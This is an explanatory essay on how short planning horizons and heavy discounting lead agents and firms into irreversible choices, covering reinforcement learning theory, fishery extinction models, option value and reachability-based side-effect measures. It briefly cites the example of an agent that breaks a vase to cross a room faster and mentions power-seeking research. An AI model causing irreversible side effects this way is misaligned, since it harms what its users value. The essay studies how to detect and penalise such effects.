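# Short-term reward maximisation and the loss of future options

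## How a short horizon can close off future states

Short-term reward maximisation means always choosing whatever gives the largest immediate reward. People and firms do it, and a good deal of software does it by design. It is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when a choice that brings an immediate reward also changes what can happen afterwards. For example, a fishing fleet that lands every fish in a bay has a record season but destroys the fishery. Something similar can happen with a recommender system, the software that picks which videos, songs or news items a person sees on an online platform. What runs out can be a natural stock such as fish or timber, the people and firms who supply a platform with content, the items that a user can still find there, or the users' own attention and goodwill.

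Economists and computer scientists both work on this problem. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning researchers call the decision-maker an agent. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a full description of its situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and ends up in a new state. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, adds that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If the state of a fishing fleet covers boats and prices but not the number of fish left, the agent can't foresee a collapse in the fish stock, however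 far ahead it plans.

The agent's task is to maximise total reward, and the best way to do so depends on the *horizon*, which is how far into the future that total extends. One way to set the horizon is with a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 one step later and as 8.1 two steps later. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.9 gives the entire future as much weight as ten steps counted in full, and γ = 0.99 as much as a hundred. Another way is to limit lookahead by counting the next few steps in full and ignoring everything after them. A *myopic policy* maximises reward over a very short horizon, in the extreme case only the next step, which is equivalent to γ = 0.

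The *reachable set* contains every state that some policy could still reach from the present one. An *irreversible action* removes the earlier state from that set. In an example from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach. Nothing has broken, but the arm cannot get the object back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that algorithms with strong guarantees tend to assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that most physical systems violate this assumption because they would break first.

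The extreme case is an action that leads to a dead end. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call a state terminal if every action there leads straight back to it, and they say an agent has more "options" in other states than in a terminal one. They use "options" in the everyday sense of open possibilities, whereas Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use the word for multi-step courses of action.

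### Take or keep

Suppose an agent starts in a state called Open, where it has two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a state called Closed, which it can never leave and where every step gives a reward of 0. "Keep" gives a reward of 2 and leaves the agent in Open, where it can choose again.

| Action in Open | Reward now | Next state | Reachable set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
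| Keep | 2 | Open | Open, Closed |
| Take | 10 | Closed | Closed |

Keeping forever is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which sums to 2/(1−γ). Taking at once is worth 10 for any γ, because every later reward is 0. The two are equal when 2/(1−γ) = 10, which gives γ = 0.8. The agent does better to take if γ is below 0.8 and to keep if it is above. For example, keeping forever is worth 4 at γ = 0.5 and 20 at γ = 0.9.

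Waiting a while and then taking never beats both. Keeping for n steps and then taking is worth (1−γⁿ) × 2/(1−γ) + γⁿ × 10, which is a weighted average of the two simple plans and so falls between them. (At exactly γ = 0.8 every plan is worth 10.)

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that one justification for a constant discount factor is a 1−γ chance that the agent dies at each step. At the threshold of γ = 0.8, that chance is one in five, so an agent that keeps can expect five rewards of 2 before it dies, or 10 in all. On this interpretation, a short horizon is sometimes sensible. For example, a fleet that will probably lose its licence next month gains little for its own catch by leaving fish in the water.

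In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), a simulated planner could collect a steady 4 points per step or wait for larger rewards. When the discount factor γ was 0.4 or below, it collected the 4s and finished with 792 points. At 0.6 or above, it finished with 33,000. At 0.5, its behaviour was erratic.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, uses this kind of threshold to define myopia more precisely. A discount factor is myopic for a given task if it is below the threshold above which the same policy is always best. In take-or-keep that threshold is 0.8, but no single value of γ below 1 avoids myopia in every task. Suppose taking gives a reward of 10 at each of ten steps before the zeros begin. Keeping is then better only when γ¹⁰ exceeds 0.8, which means γ above about 0.978.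 A discount factor of 0.95, which is high enough in the original example, now leads the agent into the dead end because the loss arrives later and is discounted more.

### Heavy discounting and short lookahead

If the agent has a limited lookahead instead of a discount, it counts every reward within that lookahead in full. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 10 for taking with 2 for keeping, so it takes. With two steps, taking and then staying in Closed gives 10, keeping twice gives 4, and keeping and then taking gives 12, so the agent keeps first.

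The two-step agent's next action depends on whether it plans again. In receding-horizon control, a standard method that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the agent plans to a fixed depth, carries out only the first action and then makes a new plan from the state it has reached. The two-step agent is still in Open, so it has the same three plans to choose from, and the one worth 12 is again the best. It therefore keeps forever, planning at every step to take at the next one. An agent with a fixed lifetime of two steps would keep once, take once and finish with 12.

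In take-or-keep, this endless postponement happens to benefit the agent, but Lattimore and Hutter constructed an environment where it leaves the agent with nothing. The agent can claim the reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on towards 1. An undiscounted agent with a two-step moving horizon always finds a slightly larger reward one step later, so it never claims one. An agent with a constant discount factor below 1 eventually claims the reward (at γ = 0.9, after waiting two steps). Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that, among discounting schemes in which a reward's weight depends only on its delay, multiplying by a constant γ at each step is the only one that never makes an agent abandon its own plan.

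Heavy discounting and short lookahead are therefore different defects, even though both can lead an agent to Closed. An agent with γ = 0.5 and unlimited lookahead counts every future reward of 0 in Closed and every reward of 2 it would give up, but it still takes because it gives future rewards so little weight. Better forecasts would not change its choice. The undiscounted one-step agent takes because it never computes the second step, and one more step of lookahead would reverse its decision.

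Looking two steps ahead is enough only because the zeros start immediately after taking. In the version where taking gives a reward of 10 for ten steps, the agent must look eleven steps ahead before keeping earns more than taking. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is no upper limit on the reward that can be lost by scoring actions one at a time. For any rule that does this and, in some state, scores action a above action b, there is an environment in which following the scores earns 0 while the best policy earns at least M, however large M is. In such an environment, a leads to a dead end and b leads to the reward M. Beam search has the same problem, even though it keeps a shortlist of high-scoring paths instead of a single one,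 because for any fixed shortlist length there is an environment where the best path drops off the list after the first step. The paper also proves that in some environments following the scores earns nothing, while a single step of lookahead earns the maximum.

These are worst-case results, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Wang and colleagues tested actual behaviour by having a language model answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts. They identified "myopic traps", first moves that scored well but led to poor regions of the graph. With step-by-step selection, the model often chose these traps and rarely recovered. The search methods all performed about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when they forced a trap. The model was LLaMA 3.1 8B, which is small and by now old, so the failure rates are a poor guide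 to current agents. The forced-move result is more informative because it traces the damage to the first choice rather than the quality of later ones.

Short lookahead does no harm if the agent has a good estimate of what each next state is worth. At γ = 0.9, Open is worth 20 and Closed is worth 0. An agent that looks one step ahead but adds the discounted worth of the state it lands in gets 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 for keeping and 10 + 0 = 10 for the alternative, so it keeps. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* states the general result that a one-step choice based on the correct long-run values is optimal in the long run. Assessing a real system therefore requires knowing both how far it searches and how it values the states where the search stops.

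### Lost reward, lost states and wrong reward

A short-sighted agent can forgo reward without losing access to any future states, so the two failures are distinct. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter has an agent choose between two loops at a junction. The left loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. Going left is best when the discount factor γ is below 0.5, and going right is best when it is above 0.5. An agent that keeps going left gives up reward on every lap, but it always returns to the junction, where it could still switch to a better policy.

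Denis's main example is similar but on a larger scale. The agent can stay where it is for a tiny reward at every step, or walk H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. It stays whenever the tiny reward is larger than γ raised to the power H. With a nearby reward of 0.01 and a walk of 100 steps, the agent leaves only if γ is above about 0.955, and Denis notes that people most often set γ around 0.9. At that value, the agent would stay indefinitely for 0.01 per step, even though it could still reach the whole environment.

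Denis also shows that forgone reward depends on whose discount factor is used to measure it. A child who eats sweets before bed is acting optimally at γ = 0, and the loss appears only when a parent scores the evening with a higher γ. A change in the reachable set, however, does not depend on the discount factor. After "take", the reachable set contains only Closed, whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

The set of reachable future states can shrink even when the reward is exactly right. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. Per trip, the direct route averages about 89 points and the safe route 80. These figures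 imply that a robot that always goes direct has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips. Its expected total is higher than the safe route's for the first 22 trips, falls behind at the 23rd and never exceeds 8,910 points, while the safe route's total grows without limit. The reward correctly counts the deliveries the owner wants, but an average over single trips leaves out the deliveries a destroyed robot can no longer make.

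An agent with a short horizon ignores dead ends rather than seeking them out, and this is sometimes harmless. Sutton and Barto note in their chapter that if actions affect only the immediate reward, a myopic agent also maximises the long-run total. Turner and colleagues give an example in which each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent with γ = 0 is then as likely to move towards the side with few onward options as towards the side with many.

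A smaller set of reachable states is not always a loss, either. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which is irreversible but which many people want. It proposes asking instead about recoverability, meaning whether the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. Take-or-keep fails that test, since the best average is 2 from Open and 0 from Closed. If Closed gave a reward of 3 per step instead of 0, "take" would still shrink the reachable set just as much, but it would be the better action at every value of γ. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point with an omelette, which no agent can cook without breaking eggs. These examples assume that the agent already knows what the lost states were worth. If it does not, closing them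 off also destroys what economists call option value, the gain from being able to learn before deciding.

A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem from a short horizon, and a longer horizon does not fix it. In Sutton and Barto's chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Looking further ahead would only help it capture more pieces. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. The agent breaks the vase, which irreversibly shrinks the set of states it can reach. No value of the discount factor γ would prevent this, because no future reward depends on the vase.

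Lengthening the horizon, at least on paper, is a fair test of whether a destructive choice comes from a short horizon or a flawed reward. If the choice disappears, the horizon was too short, and if it stays, either the reward omits something or the lost states were not worth much. Both faults can occur together, as when a platform scores its recommender on clicks within a single visit. The horizon is then only minutes long and the reward may not match what users want, so a longer horizon would fix at most the first fault.

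## Irreversible choices in economics: discounting and option value

Economists have two standard models of how a careful decision-maker can destroy something that nobody can restore. In a harvest model, a fishery owner who discounts the future heavily catches all the fish, despite knowing exactly what they will be worth. In a land-use model, a planner develops wild land too early by overlooking what people may soon learn about its value. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, presents both and stresses that they are separate approaches to separate problems. They also call for different remedies, because a lower discount rate can save the fish but doesn't make the planner account for future information.

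### A fishery with one owner

Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that a single owner with no rivals may have reason to fish a stock to extinction. This incentive can exist without the competition that people often blame for overfishing, in which a boat that holds back only leaves more fish for its rivals. In a *Science* article from the same year, quoted in a University of Washington news release, Clark argued that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" for the sake of profit.

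In the simplest version of the model, fish sell at a constant price p and cost nothing to catch. A stock of x tonnes grows naturally by F(x) tonnes a year. The owner chooses how much to catch so as to maximise total revenue, discounted at a yearly rate δ. A rate of δ = 0.05 corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.95 per year, and δ = 0.20 to about 0.82.

Suppose the owner considers leaving one more tonne of fish in the water for good. This gives up p today. In return the stock grows by an extra F′(x) tonnes every year, where F′ is the slope of the growth curve, and the owner can sell that extra growth without reducing the stock. An income of pF′(x) a year forever has a present value of pF′(x)/δ. Leaving the tonne therefore pays if F′(x) is greater than δ, and selling it pays if F′(x) is smaller. At the best stock, x*, the owner is indifferent:

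F′(x*) = δ

A constant price cancels out, so a valuable fish gets no more protection than a cheap one. Fisher derives the same condition and treats it as a comparison between two investments, the fish population and capital elsewhere in the economy. If the population's growth rate stays below the return on capital even when few fish remain, the owner earns more by selling them all and investing the money.

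A common growth curve is the logistic, F(x) = rx(1 − x/K), where r is the growth rate of a very small stock and K is the largest stock the environment can support. The slope of F is r(1 − 2x/K), and setting it equal to δ gives x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r). The table shows the results for r = 0.2 and an owner who starts with a stock of K, sells the surplus above x* at once and then catches each year's growth.

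| Discount rate δ | Best stock x* | Yearly catch afterwards | Present value of this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.375K | 0.047K | 1.56pK |
| 0.10 | 0.25K | 0.0375K | 1.125pK |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | pK |

Selling everything on the first day is worth pK at any discount rate. At δ = 0.05 this loses more than a third of the fishery's value, but at δ = 0.20 no other plan is worth more. An owner who discounts at 0.20 and keeps half the stock gets 0.5pK at once and then 0.05pK a year, the largest yearly catch the stock can sustain. That yearly income is worth 0.25pK today, so the total is 0.75pK, a quarter less than the owner would get by selling everything.

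The owner in this model has perfect foresight and unlimited lookahead. The owner chooses extinction for the same reason that an agent with γ below 0.8 chooses "take" in the take-or-keep example. Anyone who calls this outcome a mistake has to argue either that δ is too high or that the revenue leaves out something of value.

### What the harvest rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the last fish costs no more to catch than the first. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, points out that Clark's extinction result holds only if the price exceeds the cost of catching a fish even as the stock dwindles to zero. For many species, the price won't stay above that cost. Suppose each boat's catch is proportional to the stock, and at a full stock of K the cost of catching a tonne is a fifth of its price. At 0.2K the cost equals the price, and no owner has a reason to fish the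 stock below that level, however high the discount rate. Sinn adds that fish in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, may be an exception because boats can find them easily until very few are left.

Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn later checked the cost argument against data from four fisheries, two for tuna, one for prawns and one for orange roughy. According to the University of Washington, they found that fishing became unprofitable long before the stock ran out. Letting the stocks grow to the most profitable level would allow boats to catch the same amount, or slightly less, with 20 to 30% less effort. These results suggest that it is unrealistic to treat fishing at sea as costless, though four commercial fisheries can't settle the matter for every species.

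The assumption of a constant price also matters. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979) instead assumes that the benefit of a harvest rises less than proportionally with its size, as happens when a large catch lowers the price. Extinction is then still optimal if the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only when the initial stock is small.

An extreme case shows why. Suppose buyers pay full price for 0.04K tonnes a year and nothing for any more. With r = 0.2, natural growth covers that catch as long as the stock is between about 0.28K and 0.72K. An owner who starts above 0.28K can sell 0.04K every year forever, and the stock settles at about 0.72K. No policy earns more in any year, so this one is best at every discount rate. A stock that starts at 0.2K grows by only 0.032K a year, which is less than the catch. A patient owner would let it recover,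 while a sufficiently impatient one would keep selling 0.04K a year until the fish were gone.

Some species also need a minimum number of individuals to survive, because below that number deaths outpace births. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proves that at any discount rate, a profit-maximising owner will drive a stock to extinction if it is close enough to this minimum, provided the owner can still profit from fishing below it. (Tracy Lewis and Richard Schmalensee had stated the result in 1977 with a faulty proof.) This happens because recovery takes so long. Just above the minimum, the stock's surplus over it grows at most exponentially. If the surplus grows by a continuous 20% a year, it needs about 35 years to multiply a thousandfold, and at δ = 0.05 money that arrives in 35 years is worth about 18% of its face value. As the starting stock gets closer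 to the minimum, the delay grows without limit and the present value of conservation approaches zero, while fishing the stock out still earns a definite profit now.

Cropper concludes that the size of the initial stock can matter more than the discount rate. A fishery already depleted by open competition may therefore be lost even after a single patient owner takes it over.

*On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) shows that conservation can be optimal even if the discount rate exceeds the stock's growth rate everywhere, when a large stock makes each harvest more rewarding, for instance by lowering its cost. In the paper's numerical example, an extra unit of fish left in the water never yields more than 0.37 units of extra growth per period, yet at a discount rate of 0.45 the owner still conserves any stock above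 a critical size. At 0.47, only stocks of intermediate size survive. In the paper's model, a myopic owner overexploits the resource whatever the optimal outcome is.

Fishing revenue also omits the value of the living population. Fisher adds a benefit that rises with the size of the unharvested stock, to represent genetic information that breeders and medical researchers may use. For example, wheat in the American Northwest loses its resistance to rust, a fungal disease, within about five years, and breeders have to bring in new genes from wild varieties. Adding this term makes the best stock larger and extinction less likely, though a high enough discount rate can still cause extinction. The term corrects the reward and works even if the owner's horizon stays the same.

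### Developing now or waiting

The genetic value of a wild species is also uncertain, and the land-use model starts from this uncertainty. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year laid the model's foundations, and Michael Hanemann later simplified it. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) uses the simplified version to describe a planner who decides in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of wild land. Development is irreversible. At the first decision, the planner doesn't know what the land will be worth in the second period, developed or preserved, but will find out before the second decision.

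B₁(1) and B₁(0) are the first-period benefits of developing the land now and of preserving it, respectively. B₂(1) and B₂(0) are the second-period benefits of having the land developed or preserved, and E stands for an average over everything that might turn out to be true.

A planner who ignores learning replaces each uncertain benefit with its average. For this planner, preserving now is worth

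N(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

because in the second period the planner expects to choose whichever use looks better on average. A planner who anticipates learning knows that the second choice will come after the news. For this planner, preserving now is worth

L(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

Both planners value developing now at B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)], because no later news can change the use of land that is already under concrete. The whole difference between them is in how they value preservation, and that difference is the option value:

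OV = L(0) − N(0) = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

Option value can't be negative. Whatever the news turns out to be, the better use is worth at least as much as preservation and at least as much as development, so its average value can't be lower than either of theirs. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, since the larger of two numbers is a convex function of them. Option value is zero only when one use is at least as good as the other whatever the news, so that learning the news wouldn't improve the choice.

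For example, suppose development yields 5 in the second period for certain. Preservation yields 10 if researchers find something valuable on the land, which has probability 0.3, and 0 otherwise. Preservation therefore yields 3 on average, so a planner who ignores learning expects to develop eventually and values the second period at 5. A planner who waits for the researchers' results will preserve the land if they find something valuable and develop it if they don't, which is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 on average. The option value is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5.

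Now suppose developing immediately brings an extra benefit of 1 in the first period. A planner who ignores learning values developing now at 1 + 5 = 6 and waiting at 5, and so develops. But waiting is worth 6.5 when learning is counted, so the planner should wait. If the extra benefit is 2, developing now is worth 7 and is the right choice, even though the option value is still 1.5.

With the other numbers unchanged, option value depends on how undecided the planner is. It is zero when the good news is certain or impossible, and it reaches its maximum of 2.5 when the probability of good news is 0.5, where the two uses look equally good on average. A measure that only counts reachable states would give the same value in all these cases, since the same two uses remain available.

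Fisher and Hanemann note that the result doesn't require the planner to dislike risk. But they assume that benefits are proportional to the area developed, which makes the decision all or nothing. They say they can't prove in general that a planner who expects to learn develops less at first. The assumption of perfect information is less important, since Fisher reports that a similar result holds when new information only improves the planner's estimates.

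The example above has no discounting, so discounting doesn't cause the planner's error. With a discount factor γ on the second period, the option value is 1.5γ, so a more patient planner who ignores learning overlooks a larger amount. Planning again in the second period doesn't correct the error, because the planner can use the news only if the land is still wild, and may already have developed it.

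However, heavy discounting can outweigh the benefit of learning, even for someone who understands that benefit perfectly. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives an example in which a project costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. Investing at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting one period and investing only after good news is worth γ × 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5γ, where γ is the discount factor. Waiting is better only if γ is above 2/3.

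### Wild corn

Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a wild relative of corn found through a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses. If breeders could transfer the perennial trait to commercial corn, farmers would no longer need to plough and sow every year, and corn would be cheaper to grow. None of this would be possible if someone had already cleared the land.

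The calculation uses assumed probabilities and simplified supply and demand curves for US corn. Preservation has a 25% chance of producing any benefit from a new variety, up to $6.82 billion. Development has a 90% chance of a positive benefit, up to $7 billion. On average, future development is worth $3.111 billion and future preservation $0.763 billion.

A planner who looks only at these averages expects to develop the land in the second period anyway, and so develops it in the first if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by any amount. But the option value is $0.328 billion, so the correct rule is to develop now only if the difference in current benefits is greater than that. The option value is positive because there is some chance that preservation will turn out to be worth more than development, even though its average value is only a quarter as high.

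Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical and admit to "cheating", because researchers had already found the plant. A planner deciding before the search would have had to guess the odds that the area held anything useful. The $0.328 billion figure depends directly on the assumed probabilities, so it is best read as an illustration of the method.

### When developing is the way to learn

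So far, the news arrives whether or not the planner develops. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this independent learning in *Quasi-Option Value*. They were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had considered dependent learning, where the planner can get the information only by developing. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the coast of California. Nobody can be sure how much is there without drilling, so uncertainty about the oil is a reason to drill at least some exploratory wells.

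Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think such learning is less common in conservation decisions. The main uncertainty in those decisions is usually about what a wild area contains, and biologists can resolve it by studying the plants and animals without clearing the land. The information comes from this research, even though a development proposal may prompt it.

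The best choice also depends on how much development the planner needs to learn the land's value. Suppose, in the numerical example, that only development reveals whether the wild land is valuable, and that developing the whole tract now brings the extra benefit of 1. Leaving the tract alone is worth 5, and the planner learns nothing. Developing all of it is worth 6, but the planner learns the answer too late to use it. If developing a tenth of the tract is enough to reveal the answer, the planner can make an informed choice about the other nine tenths. That plan is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 6.5 = 6.45, more than developing all or none of the tract.

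Dependent learning therefore favours small experiments and does not support developing everything at once. Fisher makes the same point about pilot projects, arguing that planners who overlook what they could learn from a small development will be biased towards full development. The argument fails if a small development damages the rest of the tract or reveals too little about it. These conditions matter a great deal for reinforcement learning agents, because such agents get much of their information by acting.

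### Option value, information and investment

Option value is easy to confuse with the value of information, which is how much better off a planner is, on average, for being able to learn, if the planner makes the best first-period decision both with and without learning. Fisher and Hanemann show that option value is at least as large, because it is calculated for a planner who preserves the land in the first period. If the planner would develop at once with or without learning, the value of information is zero but option value is not.

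The other definition of option value comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment. They treat an investment opportunity like a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. They define option value as the value of being able to invest now or later, minus the value of being able to invest only now.

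*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through their standard example, a factory that makes one widget a year forever.

 

The factory costs 1,600 to build and widgets now sell for 200. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 on average. Waiting a year, then building only if the price rises, is worth 773, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600 = 173. Building next year at either price is worth 545, so the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense is 773 − 545, or about 227. The Dixit–Pindyck value is smaller because it subtracts the loss from delaying a year, about 55.

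In the land example, all three quantities vary with the extra first-period benefit of developing now. Waiting is worth 5 without learning and 6.5 with learning, and never developing is worth 3.

| Extra benefit of developing now | Total value of developing now | Best choice with learning | Value of information | Option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | Wait | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
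| 1 | 6 | Wait | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7 | Develop | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Economists disagreed about whether the two option values were the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were the same, which would have let environmental economists borrow results from finance. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in Fisher's proof. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what the decision-maker would do without learning. The two values are equal if the decision-maker would wait in the first period even without learning and the alternative to investing is worth the same in both models.

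Traeger gives the exact relation between the two values and a decision rule for each. The planner should wait if the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive. Under the other approach, the planner should develop now only if the advantage of doing so over never developing exceeds the option value plus the value of being able to develop later without new information. In the middle row of the table, that advantage is 6 − 3 = 3. The option value is 1.5 and being able to develop later is worth 5 − 3 = 2, for a total of 3.5, so the planner should wait.

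*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) favours the Dixit–Pindyck value for applied work. Traeger agrees that this value gives the simpler rule, but finds the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry value more informative about the trade-off because it separates the gain from learning from the cost of delay. This helps diagnose short-sighted decisions, since a planner can misjudge either one.

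### How much option value matters in practice

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann say that Freeman confused option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be. They describe option value as a correction, like a tax on development, that would lead a planner who ignores learning to make the right decision. A planner who already takes learning into account should not add this correction.

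Few studies estimate the size of option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than how the forests' benefits to the rest of the world were valued and how fast those benefits would rise as forests became scarcer. By contrast, a survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa suggests that option value can be large. People wanted compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more, and the amount was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents and asked about hypothetical payments, so it is weak evidence about the size of option value elsewhere.

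Waiting can also close off options. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where spending on emission cuts is hard to recover if warming proves less harmful than expected, which is a reason to wait for better science. But warming continues during the wait, and some of its damage is also irreversible, so a planner has to count the options lost by delay as well as those lost by acting.

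## Measuring what can still be reached

To calculate option value, a planner needs the payoff and probability of every future that might matter. Reinforcement learning researchers often have neither, so they measure what an agent can still reach.

A small graph is enough to compare their measures. An agent starts at a hub, H. Two-way links connect H to A and to B, and a one-way link leads from H to a dead end, D. At each step the agent crosses one link or stays where it is. The examples compare moving with staying at H, so H is the baseline. (The choice of baseline matters a great deal when designers use these measures as penalties.)

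### Reachability

The reachable set contains all four states when the agent is at H, A or B, but only D when the agent is at D. Moving to A therefore loses no states, while moving to D loses three. But a state is either in the set or not, so a state one step away counts the same as one a million steps away or one the agent has only a 1% chance of reaching.

Krakovna and colleagues define a graded version, the reachability of state y from state x:

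R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is an average over chance events. The reachability discount factor γᵣ is separate from the one the agent applies to rewards. If the agent never reaches y, N is infinite and, for γᵣ below 1, the term is 0. At γᵣ = 0.9, R(H; A) is 0.9 and R(A; B) is 0.81, because B is two steps from A. At γᵣ = 1, distance no longer matters, and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

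The simplest way to score an action with R is to ask how hard it would be to get from the new state s back to the baseline b:

Unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

This is 1 after moving to D. After moving to A, it is 0 without discounting and 0.1 at γᵣ = 0.9. But every irreversible action scores the maximum of 1, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which compares access to every state y:

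Relative reachability = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Each state that has become harder to reach adds the size of the drop, and gains count as zero. Without discounting, moving to D scores 3/4 = 0.75 and moving to A scores 0. The table shows the calculation for γᵣ = 0.9.

| Target state | R from H | R from A | R from D | Drop after moving to A | Drop after moving to D |
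|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Moving to D scores a little less than before because A and B were already a step away. Moving to A now has a small penalty, even though the agent can go back, because H, B and D are each one step further away.

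Relative reachability distinguishes small losses from large ones, but its penalty levels off quickly. Two vases, each intact or broken, have four possible states. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable and scores 0.5, while breaking both scores 0.75. Each break halves the number of states that can still be reached, so with a hundred vases the first break still adds 0.5 and the second 0.25, and the other 98 together can add no more than 0.25.

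### Attainable utility

People often want something other than arriving in a particular state, such as spending as much time as possible in A or B. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore replaced the list of states with a set of reward functions, each of which represents a goal that an agent might have. They compare taking an action a with doing nothing, ∅:

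Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the maximum discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th reward function after taking action a in state s. The sum is the total change in how well the agent could pursue the goals these functions reward. The designer chooses the reward functions, which need not include the goal the designer really cares about.

Krakovna and colleagues use an average instead of a sum and compare states instead of actions, which makes the result easy to compare with relative reachability. Suppose each of four goals gives a reward of 1 for arriving at a different state. The attainable values are then the R values in the table, but gains count as well as losses. Moving to D scores 0.725, because D is now closer, and moving to A scores 0.095.

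Other goals give very different results. If the only goal is to reach D, moving to D changes the attainable value by 0.1 and moving to A by 0.09, so the dead end and the detour score almost the same. POWER, a related measure of a single state, averages attainable value over many possible reward functions.

### Empowerment

An older measure comes from information theory. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for one quantity that would capture what money gives a person and what social status gives a chimpanzee, namely more options. One of their examples was the board game Othello, where players generally do better with more moves available. But counting moves isn't enough elsewhere, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They therefore treated the world as a communication channel, in which the agent's actions are the message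 and its sensor reading n steps later is the signal received:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions and S is the later sensor reading. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits that the reading reveals about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions p(a) that the agent could use to pick its actions. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference that it can sense.

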